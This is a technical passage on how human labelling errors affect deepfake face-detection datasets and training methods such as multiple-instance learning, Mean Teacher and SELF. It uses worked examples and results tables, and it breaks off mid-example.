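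Postiglione and colleagues pooled about six ratings per video, which raised accuracy from 74.3% to 89.0% on DF40 and from 78.4% to 92.8% on the home recordings. A majority vote among six people who erred independently, with ties broken at random, would give 88.9% and 92.9%. The match is partly luck, because the pooling also used each person's confidence and their accuracy on other videos, which should make it more accurate than a plain vote. Raters probably shared some errors, which would offset that gain.

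A majority vote can be less accurate than a single annotator when annotators tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose annotators are right 90% of the time on half the faces but only 30% of the time on the other half, because those faces mislead most people. Each annotator is right 60% of the time overall. A majority of five is right on 99% of the easy faces but only 16% of the misleading ones, which averages to 58%. Adding more annotators moves this average closer to 50%.

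There is evidence that people tend to misjudge the same photographs. Kramer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.66 between their participants' accuracy on each real photograph and that of an earlier study's participants on the same pictures.

A vote strengthens whichever answer most people give, which may be why experiments on pooling disagree. Kramer and Cartledge (2024), in *Crowds Improve Human Detection of AI-Synthesised Faces*, found that larger crowds did better, while Gray and colleagues note that Dunn's team found no advantage from pooling typical viewers. If every ChatGPT face had the 20% chance of detection that Kramer and colleagues measured on average, a majority vote of five viewers would detect only 6% of them.

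### Why the most convincing fakes get the wrong label

Annotators look for flaws and call a face real when they find none, so better forgeries are more likely to be mislabelled. Postiglione and colleagues looked at the videos where the pooled human score was off by more than 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. There were 19 such videos in DF40, and 14 were fakes that people took for real. There were 8 among the home recordings, all fakes.

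Teaching annotators to look for flaws helps only when the fakes have them. Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) quotes the lead researcher as saying that such training has had limited success, partly because the generators have become too good and partly because fraudsters may avoid flawed pictures. Dunn and colleagues found that super-recognisers respond to the unusually average look of generated faces rather than to flaws.

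Adding captions and fact-checks doesn't necessarily correct labellers' errors, because these sources tend to miss the same forgeries. A careful deceiver won't disclose the forgery in a caption, and a fact-checker is unlikely to investigate a picture that nobody doubted. A detector trained on the resulting labels can rate a polished fake as less likely to be fake than a blurry image that could be either real or fake.

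The loss from human labelling is greatest where a network could have detected differences that people can't see. *Is this real?* found that machines classified still faces very well, while people struggled. Detectors shouldn't replace people as labellers, though, because the 95 that Postiglione and colleagues tested averaged 61.0% on DF40 and 53.7% on the home recordings, well below the human participants. In *When Deepfakes Look Real*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025) take the difficulty of labelling as a reason to train on online faces without human labels.

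### When few of the faces are fake

Experiments usually show equal numbers of real and fake faces, unlike social media. *Collab* (2026), which tests a system for people to annotate videos together, uses a balanced set of 240 videos and notes that fakes make up a low share of videos on real platforms.

Take 1,000 faces from a platform where 5% are fake, and an annotator who is right 60% of the time on both classes:

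| | Marked "fake" | Marked "real" |
|---|---|---|
| 50 fake faces | 30 | 20 |
| 950 real faces | 380 | 570 |

Only 30 of the 410 faces marked "fake" (7%) are fake, compared with 5% of all the faces collected. A majority vote of five independent annotators would raise the share to 10%. An annotator would have to be right 95% of the time for even half of the faces marked "fake" to be fake.

Collectors therefore start with material that someone already suspects, where fakes are common. This can make the "real" labels unreliable instead, because even a few missed fakes can be a large share of a small real class. The final set in *Fit for Purpose?* has 214 fake images and 18 real ones. If labellers had missed just 5% of the fakes, about 11 would have been added to the 18 real images. *Fit for Purpose?* warns of a high risk of mislabelling the real items. Its labellers worked in two stages and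 checked the picture, fact-checking sites, the political context and what they could learn about the poster.

### WildDeepfake: labels from titles

Zi, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *WildDeepfake*, wanted fakes that other people had made and posted. They built the dataset in these steps:

1. They searched video-sharing sites for titles containing "deepfake" and collected over 1,200 videos.
2. They removed videos made with older editing techniques, going by the title and description.
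3. They searched by hand for the real version of each video and dropped the fakes without one. This left 707 videos.
4. Software found the faces, aligned them and grouped them into sequences.
5. Three annotators, whom the team had taught about deepfakes and their common defects, marked each sequence "real", "fake" or "unknown" by checking the video's title. They also located the source of each fake, and marked its faces "real" if they saw no obvious defects and "unknown" otherwise.
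6. The team discarded the unknown sequences and any on which the annotators disagreed.

The result was 3,805 real and 3,509 fake sequences, with 1.18 million face images in all. Zi and colleagues do not describe a later audit or estimate the remaining errors.

The labels here rely largely on video titles, so annotators' difficulty in spotting forgeries affects the labels less. A convincing fake is still labelled fake if its maker says so in the title. But a title describes a whole video, and Zi and colleagues note that internet videos can have more than ten people in a scene. The annotators had to work out which faces the title referred to, and comparing the video with its source would have helped.

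Discarding faces that annotators disagree on gives less protection against wrong labels when the same faces tend to mislead all of them. Suppose three annotators judge by eye, and each is right only 30% of the time on a set of misleading faces. All three agree on 37% of these faces, so the rule discards the other 63%, but 93% of the faces it keeps have the wrong label.

### Deepfake-Eval-2024: labels from research

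Chandra and colleagues collected media whose authenticity people had already questioned, instead of searching for the word "deepfake". Most items came from users of TrueMedia.org, a non-profit site where journalists, and later the general public, could submit media they had doubts about. Others came from posts on X that readers had flagged as possibly manipulated. The team removed duplicates and anything without a photorealistic face, then labelled the rest.

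Three experienced labellers and four research interns did the labelling. They first looked for the original with a reverse image search, or for an article by a fact-checking organisation, and judged how far to trust the source. If a picture appeared only on social media, they read the comments for clues. When the search was inconclusive, they examined the picture itself. They labelled an image fake if it showed at least three signs from a list that included waxy skin, merged fingers and misspelled text. For videos of people talking, they mainly checked whether the lips matched the sound.

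Some labelling rules rely on a reasonable guess instead of evidence. The codebook marks a face swap from 2023 or later as fake, because most recent swaps use AI, and an earlier one as unknown. It also marks a whole item as fake if any part is AI-made, so real faces in that item can be labelled fake, as happened with bystanders in DFDC. The detectors that Chandra and colleagues tested were 31% less accurate on videos that mixed real and altered faces.

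The team excluded everything it marked "unknown". For an audit, its leader then reviewed a random 10% of the data, leaving out items the leader had labelled:

| | Items checked | Any disagreement | "Real" against "fake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos | 243 | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Images | 269 | 9% | 0% |
| Audio | 342 | 7.9% | 0.6% |

Most disagreements were about whether an item should have been "unknown". The audit measures agreement, so it doesn't quite support Chandra and colleagues' inference that a detector should be able to reach at least 90% accuracy on the data. The leader used the same codebook and could search the same sources, so a forgery with no visible flaws and no traceable original could mislead both reviewers. Still, the audit shows that the labellers applied their rules consistently, something readers can't tell about WildDeepfake's labellers from its published description.

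### Wrong labels in a test set

Wrong labels in test data leave the detector as it is but change its score. Let a be the share of fakes among the faces labelled "real", and b the share of real faces among those labelled "fake". If the errors are random, a detector with a true AUC of A gets

measured AUC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b)(A − 0.5)

AUC compares pairs of faces, one labelled real and one labelled fake. If one label is wrong, both faces belong to the same class, so the detector has a 50% chance of ranking them in the order the labels imply. If both labels are wrong, a correct ranking counts as an error. When 10% of the labels in one group and 2% in the other are wrong (a = 0.10 and b = 0.02), even a perfect detector scores only 0.94.

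The formula can also show when wrong labels do not explain a fall in AUC. GenConViT, a video detector, had an AUC of 0.96 on its original test data and 0.63 on Deepfake-Eval-2024. For random label errors alone to cause that fall, a and b would have to add up to about 0.72. The video audit found only 2.1% disagreement between "real" and "fake", so domain shift is a far better explanation. When Chandra and colleagues trained GenConViT further on part of the new data, its AUC on the rest rose to 0.82.

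Labelling errors on convincing fakes can make a worse detector score higher than a better one. Suppose a test set has 100 real faces and 100 fakes, and the only labelling errors are that annotators have marked the ten best fakes as real. Detector A classifies every face correctly, while detector B mistakes only those ten fakes for real faces. Measured against the labels, A scores 95% and B scores 100%.

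| | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 100% | 95% |
| Detector B | 95% | 100% |

The test counts A's ten best detections as false alarms and scores B higher for making the same mistakes as the annotators, so a developer who trusted the test would choose B.

Labels that depend on detectors can inflate scores in a similar way. When Chandra and colleagues couldn't trace an audio clip, they marked it fake only if it had an audible sign of forgery and at least two commercial detectors classified it as fake. The best commercial detector reached 89% accuracy on audio, compared with 78% for the best one on video. Chandra and colleagues think the labelling method probably explains the strong audio results.

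## Multiple-instance learning: training on video labels without copying them to every face

Multiple-instance learning (MIL) applies a video's label only to the video as a whole, which avoids the errors that come from copying it to every face. MIL treats the video as a "bag" and its faces as "instances", and a bag counts as fake if at least one instance is. The detector still scores every face, but the training labels don't identify the forged faces in a fake video, so it has to learn to recognise them from what appears in fake videos but not in real ones.

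### The classical rule

Training needs a rule that turns face scores into a video score. Let p_j be the probability that face j is fake. If the faces are independent, the chance that all of them are real is the product of the terms (1 − p_j), so the chance that the video is fake is

p = 1 − Π (1 − p_j)

Scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.92. A plain average would give only 0.37.

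For a real video, the loss is −log(1 − p), which works out to −Σ log(1 − p_j). This is the usual cross-entropy with the label "real" on every face, so real videos still give their label to each face. For a fake video the loss is −log p, and its derivative with respect to one face's score is

∂L/∂p_j = −(1/p) Π (1 − p_k), where the product runs over every face k except j.

If any of those other faces scores close to 1, its term (1 − p_k) is close to 0 and so is the whole product. Face j then has almost no influence on training. In the example, the derivative is −0.88 for the face that scored 0.9 and only −0.10 for each of the others.

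Li, Mao and colleagues (2020) describe this as a vanishing gradient in *Sharp Multiple Instance Learning for DeepFake Video Detection*. In their main text, the product runs over all the faces, including j, which would make the derivative the same for every face. The version in their appendix is correct.

A vanishing gradient is fine if only one face is forged, because the detector has found that face and shouldn't flag the others. It is a problem when the same swapped face appears in 20 frames, because the detector then learns from the easiest frame and not from the other 19.

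The rule can also combine many low scores into a high one. If 32 crops from a real video each score 0.05, the video scores 0.81. That would be reasonable if the scores were independent evidence, but crops of the same person share most of their errors.

### Sharp MIL

Li and colleagues' alternative, Sharp MIL, adds up the log-odds of the faces instead:

p = 1 / (1 + Π (1/p_j − 1))

Each term in the product is the odds that a face is real. For scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 the terms are 9, 9 and 1/9, their product is 9, and the video scores 0.1. The two real-looking faces have outvoted the forged one, which contradicts the definition of a fake bag. Li and colleagues therefore raise each term to a power α_j, a weight that the network learns:

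p = 1 / (1 + Π (1/p_j − 1)^α_j)

The weights of a video's faces add up to 1. With weights of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9, the same three faces give a video score of about 0.85. The video score is a weighted average in log-odds, the form that the Purdue team used on the DFDC clips.

Under the unweighted rule, the derivative of a fake video's loss with respect to a face's log-odds is −(1 − p) for every face, so training pushes bystanders towards "fake" as hard as it pushes the forged face. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Unified Video and Image Representation for Video Face Forgery Detection*, derive the same result, divided by the number of frames, for plain averaging of log-odds. Copied labels also push bystanders towards "fake", but the harm is milder here because the push fades once the whole video scores close to 1.

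As in the Purdue network, the weight on each face scales how strongly the video's label affects training on that face. Sharp MIL therefore keeps real faces in a fake video from being trained as fake only if the network puts its weight on the forged faces. Li and colleagues show an example sequence in which it does.

They also made a version that combines features from two or three neighbouring frames. Forgery software usually alters each frame separately, so a forged face can jitter in a way that isn't visible in any single frame.

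### Results on FFPMS and DFDC

To test the method on partly forged videos, Li and colleagues built a dataset called FFPMS. They took 20 frames from each test video in the most heavily compressed version of FaceForensics++ and replaced between 1 and 19 of the fake frames with the matching real ones. This gave 14,000 frames with known labels. For training, they replaced a quarter of the fake frames in the same way and gave Sharp MIL only the video labels.

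The table gives percentage accuracy on whole videos. The first four columns cover the forgery methods in FFPMS, and the last covers the DFDC preview, an earlier, smaller release with 4,113 fakes.

| Method | Deepfakes | Face2Face | FaceSwap | NeuralTextures | DFDC preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception, average score | 80.4 | 77.1 | 80.4 | 70.0 | 84.6 |
| Xception, highest score | 85.4 | 78.2 | 85.7 | 65.7 | 76.9 |
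| Sharp MIL | 90.4 | 81.1 | 86.1 | 78.6 | 83.8 |
| Sharp MIL, neighbouring frames | 90.7 | 82.5 | 88.6 | 75.4 | 85.1 |

On FFPMS, Sharp MIL beats averaged Xception scores by 4 to 10 points. The single-frame version gets most of this gain, so the method isn't just detecting the cuts where Li and colleagues spliced in real frames. But they mention mixing real frames into the training videos only for their own model, so the comparison may not be entirely fair.

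On DFDC the advantage almost disappears. The single-frame version does slightly worse than averaged Xception scores. The version with neighbouring frames beats them by half a point, about four videos in a test set of 780, and ties with D-FWA, a detector that looks for warping in single frames. One likely reason is that the preview clips show only about one face per frame, so copying a fake video's label to every face would mislabel few real ones.

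Li and colleagues compare Sharp MIL with an older form of MIL on FaceForensics++, where nearly every frame of a fake video is fake. Sharp MIL was 2 to 8 points more accurate under heavy compression. A vanishing gradient should do the most harm on fully forged videos, because it makes the detector ignore many correct examples. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the gradient matters, but it provides little evidence about partly forged videos.

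### Several people in the shot

FFPMS mixes real and fake frames of one person. *Face Forensics in the Wild* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021) instead uses videos of several people in which only some have altered faces. Its dataset, FFIW10K, has 10,000 forged and 10,000 real videos, each about 12 seconds long, with an average of 3.15 faces per frame and as many as 15. The footage comes from YouTube, and the team swapped faces with three existing programs.

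They also automated quality control by training a network to estimate how far along in its training a generator was when it made a given face. Because a generator's pictures improve as it trains, they used the estimate as a quality score and discarded swapped faces that scored too low. The finished dataset has labels for 3.2 million real faces and 1.1 million fake ones, so researchers can train on video labels and check the results face by face.

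Zhou and colleagues' detector works on tracks, each of which follows one person's face through the video:

1. It compares the frames of a track over short and long stretches and summarises them in one list of features, Y_k.
2. It gives each track a weight a_k. The weights are positive and add up to 1.
3. It adds up the weighted features, Σ a_k Y_k, and classifies the video from the result.
4. It marks a track as fake if its weight exceeds 0.75.

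The training loss is the cross-entropy on the video label plus a sparsity term, meant to concentrate the weight on a few tracks. The paper gives this term as 0.001 times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is always 1, so the term is a constant and can't affect training. Yet Zhou and colleagues report that removing it lowered precision in finding fake faces from 30.8% to 28.5%. Either their code uses a different formula, or the difference comes from chance variation between training runs.

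The 0.75 cut-off has a similar problem. Since the weights add up to 1, at most one track can exceed the cut-off, so the detector can never mark two swapped people in the same video. If there is only one track, its weight is 1 whether the face is real or fake. A high weight therefore shows that the detector relied on that face, but only the video score indicates whether it detected a forgery.

Most earlier detectors failed to train properly on FFIW10K's video labels because the fake videos contain so many real faces. Zhou and colleagues therefore gave those detectors the face labels:

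| Detector | Labels used in training | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | Face | 54.1% | 0.561 |
| FWA | Face | 60.2% | 0.631 |
| I3D | Face | 68.8% | 0.695 |
| Sharp MIL | Video | 59.8% | 0.612 |
| Zhou and colleagues' model | Video | 69.4% | 0.709 |

The detectors differ in design as well as in labels, so their similar scores don't show that video labels are as good as face labels. I3D analyses motion, and Zhou and colleagues' model has its own way of summarising a track. When they replaced that method with taking the highest value of each feature, AUC fell from 0.709 to 0.662, a far bigger gap than the one between their model and I3D. A fair test would train the same network on each kind of label, but they don't report one.

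They do test the attention weights within their own model. Learned weights performed clearly better than averaging the tracks equally (AUC 0.668), but only a little better than taking the highest value of each feature across tracks (0.695). The best accuracy in the table is below 70%, on a test where guessing gets about half right.

### Finding the forged seconds

More recent work uses bags for weakly supervised temporal forgery localisation, which means finding the start and end of each altered segment after training only on labels for whole videos. The two usual datasets, LAV-DF and AV-Deepfake1M, contain altered sound as well as altered faces. In LAV-DF, altered segments last 0.65 seconds on average, in videos that average 8.58 seconds. AV-Deepfake1M is larger and harder, with about 3.6% of its running time forged, compared with 7.6% in LAV-DF.

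A predicted segment counts as correct if it overlaps enough with the true one. Overlap is the time the two segments share, divided by the total time they cover together. If the forgery runs from 1.0 to 1.6 seconds and the prediction from 1.1 to 1.8, the overlap is 0.5/0.8, or 0.63.

*A Multimodal Deviation Perceiving Framework for Weakly-Supervised Temporal Forgery Localization* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MDP, which scores each short segment of a video and averages the scores to get the video's score. An added loss trains the network to make features change more from one segment to the next in fake videos and less in real ones. MDP can tell roughly where a forgery is but not exactly where it starts and ends. On LAV-DF, its average precision is 84.6% when the predicted and true forged segments must overlap by at least 0.5, but 0.6% when they must overlap by at least 0.95. UMMAFormer,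 which trains on the exact times of forgeries, gets 98.8% and 53.9%.

*Weakly Supervised Multimodal Temporal Forgery Localization via Multitask Learning* (Xu, Lu and Luo, 2025) describes WMMT, which trains separate branches for sound, picture and the two together. WMMT first predicts which of these is forged, then uses the matching branch to find the forged segments. Its training labels specify whether the forgery is in the sound, the picture or both, so they carry more information than "real" or "fake".

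GEM-TFL (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses only real-or-fake video labels. During training, it divides the "fake" label into three types that are not labelled in the data. It alternates between estimating how likely each fake video is to belong to each type and updating the network to fit those estimates. Zhu and colleagues think three types work best because they come to match forged sound, forged picture and both. GEM-TFL then smooths the frame scores, merges fragments into longer segments, and trains a second network on those segments as if they were true labels.

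The last step makes the method similar to ordinary supervised training, except that the labels are guesses. On AV-Deepfake1M, average precision rose from 5.1% for the basic MIL model to 23.8% with the hidden types, 31.9% after smoothing and merging, and 42.7% with the second network.

Zhu and colleagues retrained the competing methods for comparison. The figures are average precision, averaged over required overlaps from 0.1 to 0.7:

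| Method | Training labels | LAV-DF | AV-Deepfake1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDP | Real or fake | 60.0% | 3.7% |
| WMMT | Four-way | 73.3% | 34.3% |
| GEM-TFL | Real or fake | 77.6% | 42.7% |
| MFMS | Exact times | 97.3% | 94.1% |

On the harder dataset, GEM-TFL, the best method trained without exact times, gets less than half the precision of MFMS. If the overlap must reach 0.7, GEM-TFL's precision falls to 12.2%, while that of MFMS falls only to 92.5%.

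MDP's 3.7% is far below the 47.8% that its developers report for the same dataset. They used only real videos and videos with both sound and picture forged, which probably explains most of the difference. ActionFormer, which trains on exact times, also drops from 99.0% in the MDP developers' comparison to 66.9% in Zhu and colleagues'.

These figures are also limited as evidence about faces, because much of the success in finding forged segments may come from the audio. When Xu, Lu and Luo trained on LAV-DF, average precision was 89.0% with the audio alone and 55.2% with the visual track alone.

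Exact times lose their advantage when the forgeries change. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Forgery Traces from Reconstruction Error*, trained detectors on AV-Deepfake1M and tested them on LAV-DF. Their method, RT-DeepLoc, uses only four-way video labels and scored 16.7%, compared with 12.8% for UMMAFormer and 11.6% for MFMS, which both train on exact times. GEM-TFL scored 17.1% in the same test. All of these scores are poor, and when Zhu and colleagues trained on LAV-DF and tested on AV-Deepfake1M, nearly every method without exact times scored zero. Still, the results on LAV-DF suggest that precise labels for old forgeries are of limited help with new ones.

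### When a "real" video is fake

MIL allows for real faces in fake videos but assumes that real videos contain no fake ones. Suppose annotators label a forged video as real, and the detector correctly scores each of 32 crops of the swapped face at 0.95. The classical rule then treats all 32 crops as real. The derivative of the loss with respect to each face's log-odds is 0.95, so the total push in the wrong direction is about 30.

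MIL does not reduce the harm from fake videos labelled "real", but it greatly reduces the harm from the opposite mistake, labelling a real video "fake". The derivative for each face is then −p_j(1 − p)/p, and the total over all faces is at most 1 in size, however many faces there are. One high-scoring face is enough to satisfy the label. Copying the label "fake" to 32 real faces that each score 0.05 would instead give a total of about 30.

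The weights in the weighted version of Sharp MIL add up to 1, which limits the total to 1 for every video. But correctly labelled videos have the same limit, so a mislabelled one still counts as much as any other.

This makes MIL a good match for DFDC, where Facebook knew which clips it had not altered. MIL is much less suited to videos collected online, because when people label by eye, most of their errors are fakes labelled as real.

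RT-DeepLoc depends on real videos in another way. Using only videos labelled "real", it hides 75% of each video's segments and trains a network to reconstruct their features from the rest. It then treats large reconstruction errors as signs of forgery. If some of the training videos are actually fake, the network also learns to reconstruct forgeries, so its errors on them shrink and they become harder to detect.

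### Settling on one easy face

Suppose a video has two swapped faces, a clumsy one that scores 0.95 and a polished one that scores 0.30. The classical rule gives the video 0.965, so the loss is already small. The derivative of the loss with respect to the polished face's log-odds is −0.011. If that face had its own correct label, the derivative would be −0.70, about 64 times as large.

The detector classifies this video correctly but learns almost nothing about the better forgery, so it may miss a later video that contains only forgeries of that quality. Attention can make this worse, because training raises the weight of whichever face already looks most fake, and since the weights must add up to 1, the other faces get less.

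One remedy is to average the k highest-scoring frames, so that several frames have to look fake. RT-DeepLoc selects the frames with the largest reconstruction errors in a similar way, and Guo and colleagues got their best results with 10 frames. Selecting 5 missed some kinds of forgery, while selecting 15 or 20 included real frames and treated them as fake, which brought back the label noise that MIL is meant to avoid. The best number depends on how much of a video is forged, which can't be determined from the video label.

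### Whether a bag gives enough guidance

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Unified Video and Image Representation for Boosted Video Face Forgery Detection*, object that a video label simply contains too little information about its frames, whatever rule combines the scores. They tested this on ForgeryNet, a large collection in which most of the forged videos are only partly forged. All the detectors in this comparison use the same basic network:

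| Training | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Video labels, without MIL | 80.9% | 0.887 |
| Attention-based MIL | 81.4% | 0.883 |
| Sharp MIL | 81.4% | 0.883 |
| Video labels plus 100,000 labelled images (UVIF) | 85.3% | 0.935 |

MIL raised accuracy by half a point and slightly lowered AUC. UVIF, the team's own method, did far better by training one network on both videos and separate face images with their own labels. Its image classifier also assigns pseudo-labels to the video frames, but most of the gain comes from the added images, since accuracy was 84.4% without the pseudo-labels. With only 20,000 images, the full method reached 83.1%.

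This is strong evidence that some face labels help more than a better way of combining scores. But it doesn't separate the effect of the labels from that of the extra pictures, because UVIF trains on 100,000 faces that the other detectors never see, and those faces come from the same collection as the test videos. On the DFDC preview, where the extra images came from a different collection, UVIF with the same network got 83.4%, which is 2.3 points better than the network without the images but below the 85.1% that Li and colleagues report for Sharp MIL with neighbouring frames. A larger UVIF network got 87.0%.

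## Mean Teacher: learning from an averaged copy of the detector

Multiple-instance learning needs a label for every video and relies on the "real" labels being correct. Mean Teacher can also use faces with no label or an unreliable one. Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, built it from two copies of one network. The student learns by gradient descent, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. Part of the training loss compares the two copies' scores for the same face, which requires no label.

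### One training step on a batch of faces

The teacher starts as an exact copy of the student. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of faces, most of them without labels. In tests on house numbers, Tarvainen and Valpola used 1 labelled picture and 99 unlabelled ones.
2. Make two altered views of each face, for example by shifting or flipping it at random.
3. Give the first view to the student, which returns a score p.
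4. Give the second view to the teacher, which returns a score p′.
5. Compute the loss. Labelled faces contribute the usual cross-entropy between p and the label. All faces, labelled or not, contribute a consistency loss, (p − p′)².
6. Change the student's weights by one gradient step. The teacher's scores count as fixed targets, so this step leaves the teacher alone.
7. Move the teacher's weights a little towards the student's.

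In symbols, the loss and the averaging step are

L = (cross-entropy on labelled faces) + λ · (average of (p − p′)² over all faces)

θ′ₜ = α θ′ₜ₋₁ + (1 − α) θₜ

Here θ stands for the student's weights and θ′ for the teacher's. The number λ sets how much consistency counts, and the decay α is slightly below 1.

Suppose the student gives an unlabelled face a score of p = 0.4 and the teacher gives it p′ = 0.7. The consistency loss is (p − p′)² = 0.09. Its derivative with respect to the student's log-odds is 2(p − p′)p(1 − p) ≈ −0.14, so the gradient step raises the student's score. If both networks score the face 0.1, the loss is zero and the face has no effect on training, even if it is a fake.

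The squared differences are small, so λ can be large, and Tarvainen and Valpola set it as high as 100 in some experiments. But an untrained teacher's targets are useless, so they start λ near zero. They multiply its final value by e^(−5(1−x)²), where x rises from 0 to 1 over the first 40,000 steps in the house-number tests. The multiplier is only 0.29 halfway through this period.

After training, either network can serve as the detector, though the teacher is usually the more accurate one.

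### How far back the average reaches

Applying the averaging step n times gives

θ′ₙ = αⁿ θ₀ + (1 − α) Σ αⁿ⁻ⁱ θᵢ

where the sum runs over steps 1 to n. The last k steps together make up 1 − αᵏ of the teacher. That share reaches one half when k = ln 0.5 / ln α, which is 69 steps for a decay of 0.99 and 693 steps for 0.999. Tarvainen and Valpola used 0.99 for the first 40,000 steps on house numbers, because the student improves quickly at first and its old weights soon become out of date, and 0.999 after that.

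Averaging helps because every batch pushes the student in a slightly different direction. If these fluctuations were independent from step to step, a decay of 0.99 would shrink them to about 7% of their size, and a decay of 0.999 to about 2%. Successive versions of the student resemble each other, so the real reduction is smaller.

The teacher averages the student's weights over only a short stretch of training. FaceForensics++ has 720 real training videos and four fakes of each, so taking 32 frames per video gives 115,200 crops. With batches of 32, one pass through them takes 3,600 steps. At a decay of 0.999, more than half of the teacher's average comes from the last fifth of a pass. Networks usually need many passes to memorise wrong labels, so once the student has settled on a wrong label, the teacher will come to predict it too, long before training ends.

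### The original results

Tarvainen and Valpola tested the method on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They compared it with training on the labels alone and with the Π model, an older scheme in which the student is its own teacher. The figures are error rates:

| Data | Labels | Labels only | Π model | Mean Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 250 | 27.8% | 9.7% | 4.4% |
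| SVHN | 73,257 (all) | 2.8% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 20.7% | 13.2% | 12.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 (all) | 5.8% | 6.1% | 5.9% |

Mean Teacher's gains are large when there are few labels and disappear when all the labels are used. On CIFAR-10, most of the gain comes from the consistency loss, which the Π model also uses, and averaging adds less than a percentage point.

With 500 labelled house numbers, adding another 500,000 unlabelled ones cut the error from 4.2% to 2.5%, as good as using all 73,257 labels. This result makes the method attractive for faces. However, the extra house numbers came from the same collection as the labelled ones, while forged faces from the internet often come from different sources than the labelled faces.

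On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, Mean Teacher cut the error with 10% of the labels from the previous best of 35.2% to 9.1%. Much of that improvement probably came from a better network, since changing the network alone cut Mean Teacher's error on CIFAR-10 from 12.3% to 6.3%. In 2017, a rival method already did better than Mean Teacher on CIFAR-10 when both used the smaller network.

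Another experiment matters more for forgeries. Without random shifts and flips, Mean Teacher's error on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels rose from 12.3% to 17.7%, slightly worse than the Π model's. The method depends on alterations that change the picture but not the correct label. A house number stays the same after a two-pixel shift, but it is harder to know which alterations leave a forgery recognisable.

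### Using the teacher to find wrong labels

Tarvainen and Valpola assumed that their labels were correct. To use Mean Teacher on noisy labels, a developer can compare each label with the teacher's score.

When an annotator labels a fake face "real", that label pushes the student's fake score for the face down, while correctly labelled fakes with similar traces push it up, so the score fluctuates during training. The teacher averages out these fluctuations and tends to keep classifying the face correctly for longer. A label that contradicts the teacher's prediction is therefore suspect, provided that the student hasn't yet memorised the label.

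One response is to give a suspect label less weight in the loss. *Label Noise-Resistant Mean Teaching for Weakly Supervised Fake News Detection* (2022) does this for news posts and also uses the two networks to refine the labels. A simple version of the weight would be 1 − |y − p′|, so the label "real" on a face that the teacher scores 0.9 would get a weight of 0.1.

It is difficult to decide when to start correcting labels with the teacher's predictions, because the teacher is unreliable early in training and has memorised the label errors later. *AIO2* (Liu, Albrecht and colleagues, 2024) addresses this for aerial photographs whose labels omit some of the buildings. The errors are in one direction, as they are when annotators miss fakes but rarely label real faces as fake. The method tracks the teacher's accuracy on the noisy labels, which changes more smoothly than the student's, and uses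 the slope of this accuracy curve to judge when memorisation is starting. It then returns to an earlier version of both networks and starts adding missing buildings to the labels from the teacher's predictions.

### SELF: dropping the label and keeping the picture

Nguyen, Mummadi and colleagues (2019), in *SELF*, delete suspect labels and keep the pictures as unlabelled examples. SELF stands for "self-ensemble label filtering" and works in rounds:

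1. Train a student and an averaged teacher on all the labels, and keep the version that does best on a validation set, whose labels may also be noisy.
2. Use this version to predict the class of every training picture.
3. Add each prediction to a running average of that picture's predictions from earlier rounds.
4. Delete the label if it differs from the class with the highest average.
5. Train again, with cross-entropy on the remaining labels and the consistency loss on every picture.
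6. Stop when accuracy on the validation set no longer improves.

Every round starts from the original labels, so a correct label that the program deleted in one round can return in the next. The method also keeps two averages, one of the network's weights and one of its predictions. The prediction average goes back over whole rounds of training, much further than a few hundred steps.

Nguyen and colleagues gave some of the CIFAR-10 pictures a wrong label at random and measured accuracy on clean test pictures:

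| Training | 40% wrong labels | 80% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 83.2% | 41.4% |
| Filtering, no averaged teacher | 87.4% | 49.6% |
| Mean Teacher, no filtering | 93.7% or 90.4% | 52.5% |
| Both, without averaged predictions | 93.8% | 57.4% |
| SELF | 93.7% | 69.9% |

Two different figures are reported for plain Mean Teacher at 40% noise. If the higher one is right, filtering added nothing at that noise level. At 80% noise it added 17 points, mostly from averaging the predictions. Filtering also helped on ImageNet with 40% wrong labels, where an ordinary network reached 56.3%, Mean Teacher 63.0% and SELF 71.3%.

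Keeping the pictures improves accuracy when many labels are wrong. When Nguyen and colleagues discarded the pictures along with their labels, accuracy at 80% noise fell from 69.9% to 60.0%, though at 40% noise it hardly changed. Using a clean validation set of 1,000 pictures raised accuracy at 80% noise from 69.9% to 79.9%, about the same gain as keeping the pictures.

### SELF's rule with only two classes

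The results at 80% noise can't carry over to deepfakes. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so with 80% of labels wrong, the correct label appears on 20% of the pictures in a class and each of the nine wrong ones on about 9%. The correct label is still the most common, so the network can learn it. With only two labels, "real" and "fake", 80% wrong labels would teach the detector to swap them.

Nguyen and colleagues also ran a closer comparison, swapping labels between similar classes such as cat and dog. At a 40% swap rate, SELF reached 89.1% accuracy, against 80.1% for ordinary training. Five of the ten classes kept all their labels, so the test is easier than the 40% rate suggests.

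For faces, the rule is to keep a "fake" label if the teacher's averaged score is above 0.5 and a "real" label if it is below. Whether this works depends on which label is more common among faces that look alike.

In theory, SELF's rule suits the copied labels of DFDC if the developer first balances the real and fake clips. In the earlier example of three people per clip and equal numbers of real and fake clips, a detector trained on copied labels scores swapped faces 1 and all real faces 0.4. The rule would delete the label "fake" from the 200 bystanders and keep every correct label. The actual training data has five fake clips for each real one, so without balancing, real faces would score 0.77. The rule would then keep the bystanders' wrong labels and delete the correct ones from the real clips.

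With convincing fakes, filtering can make the labels worse. Take 100 faces that share a faint pixel pattern, of which 95 are fake, and annotators who miss 60% of those fakes:

| | Labelled "fake" | Labelled "real" |
|---|---|---|
| 95 fake faces | 38 | 57 |
| 5 real faces | 0 | 5 |

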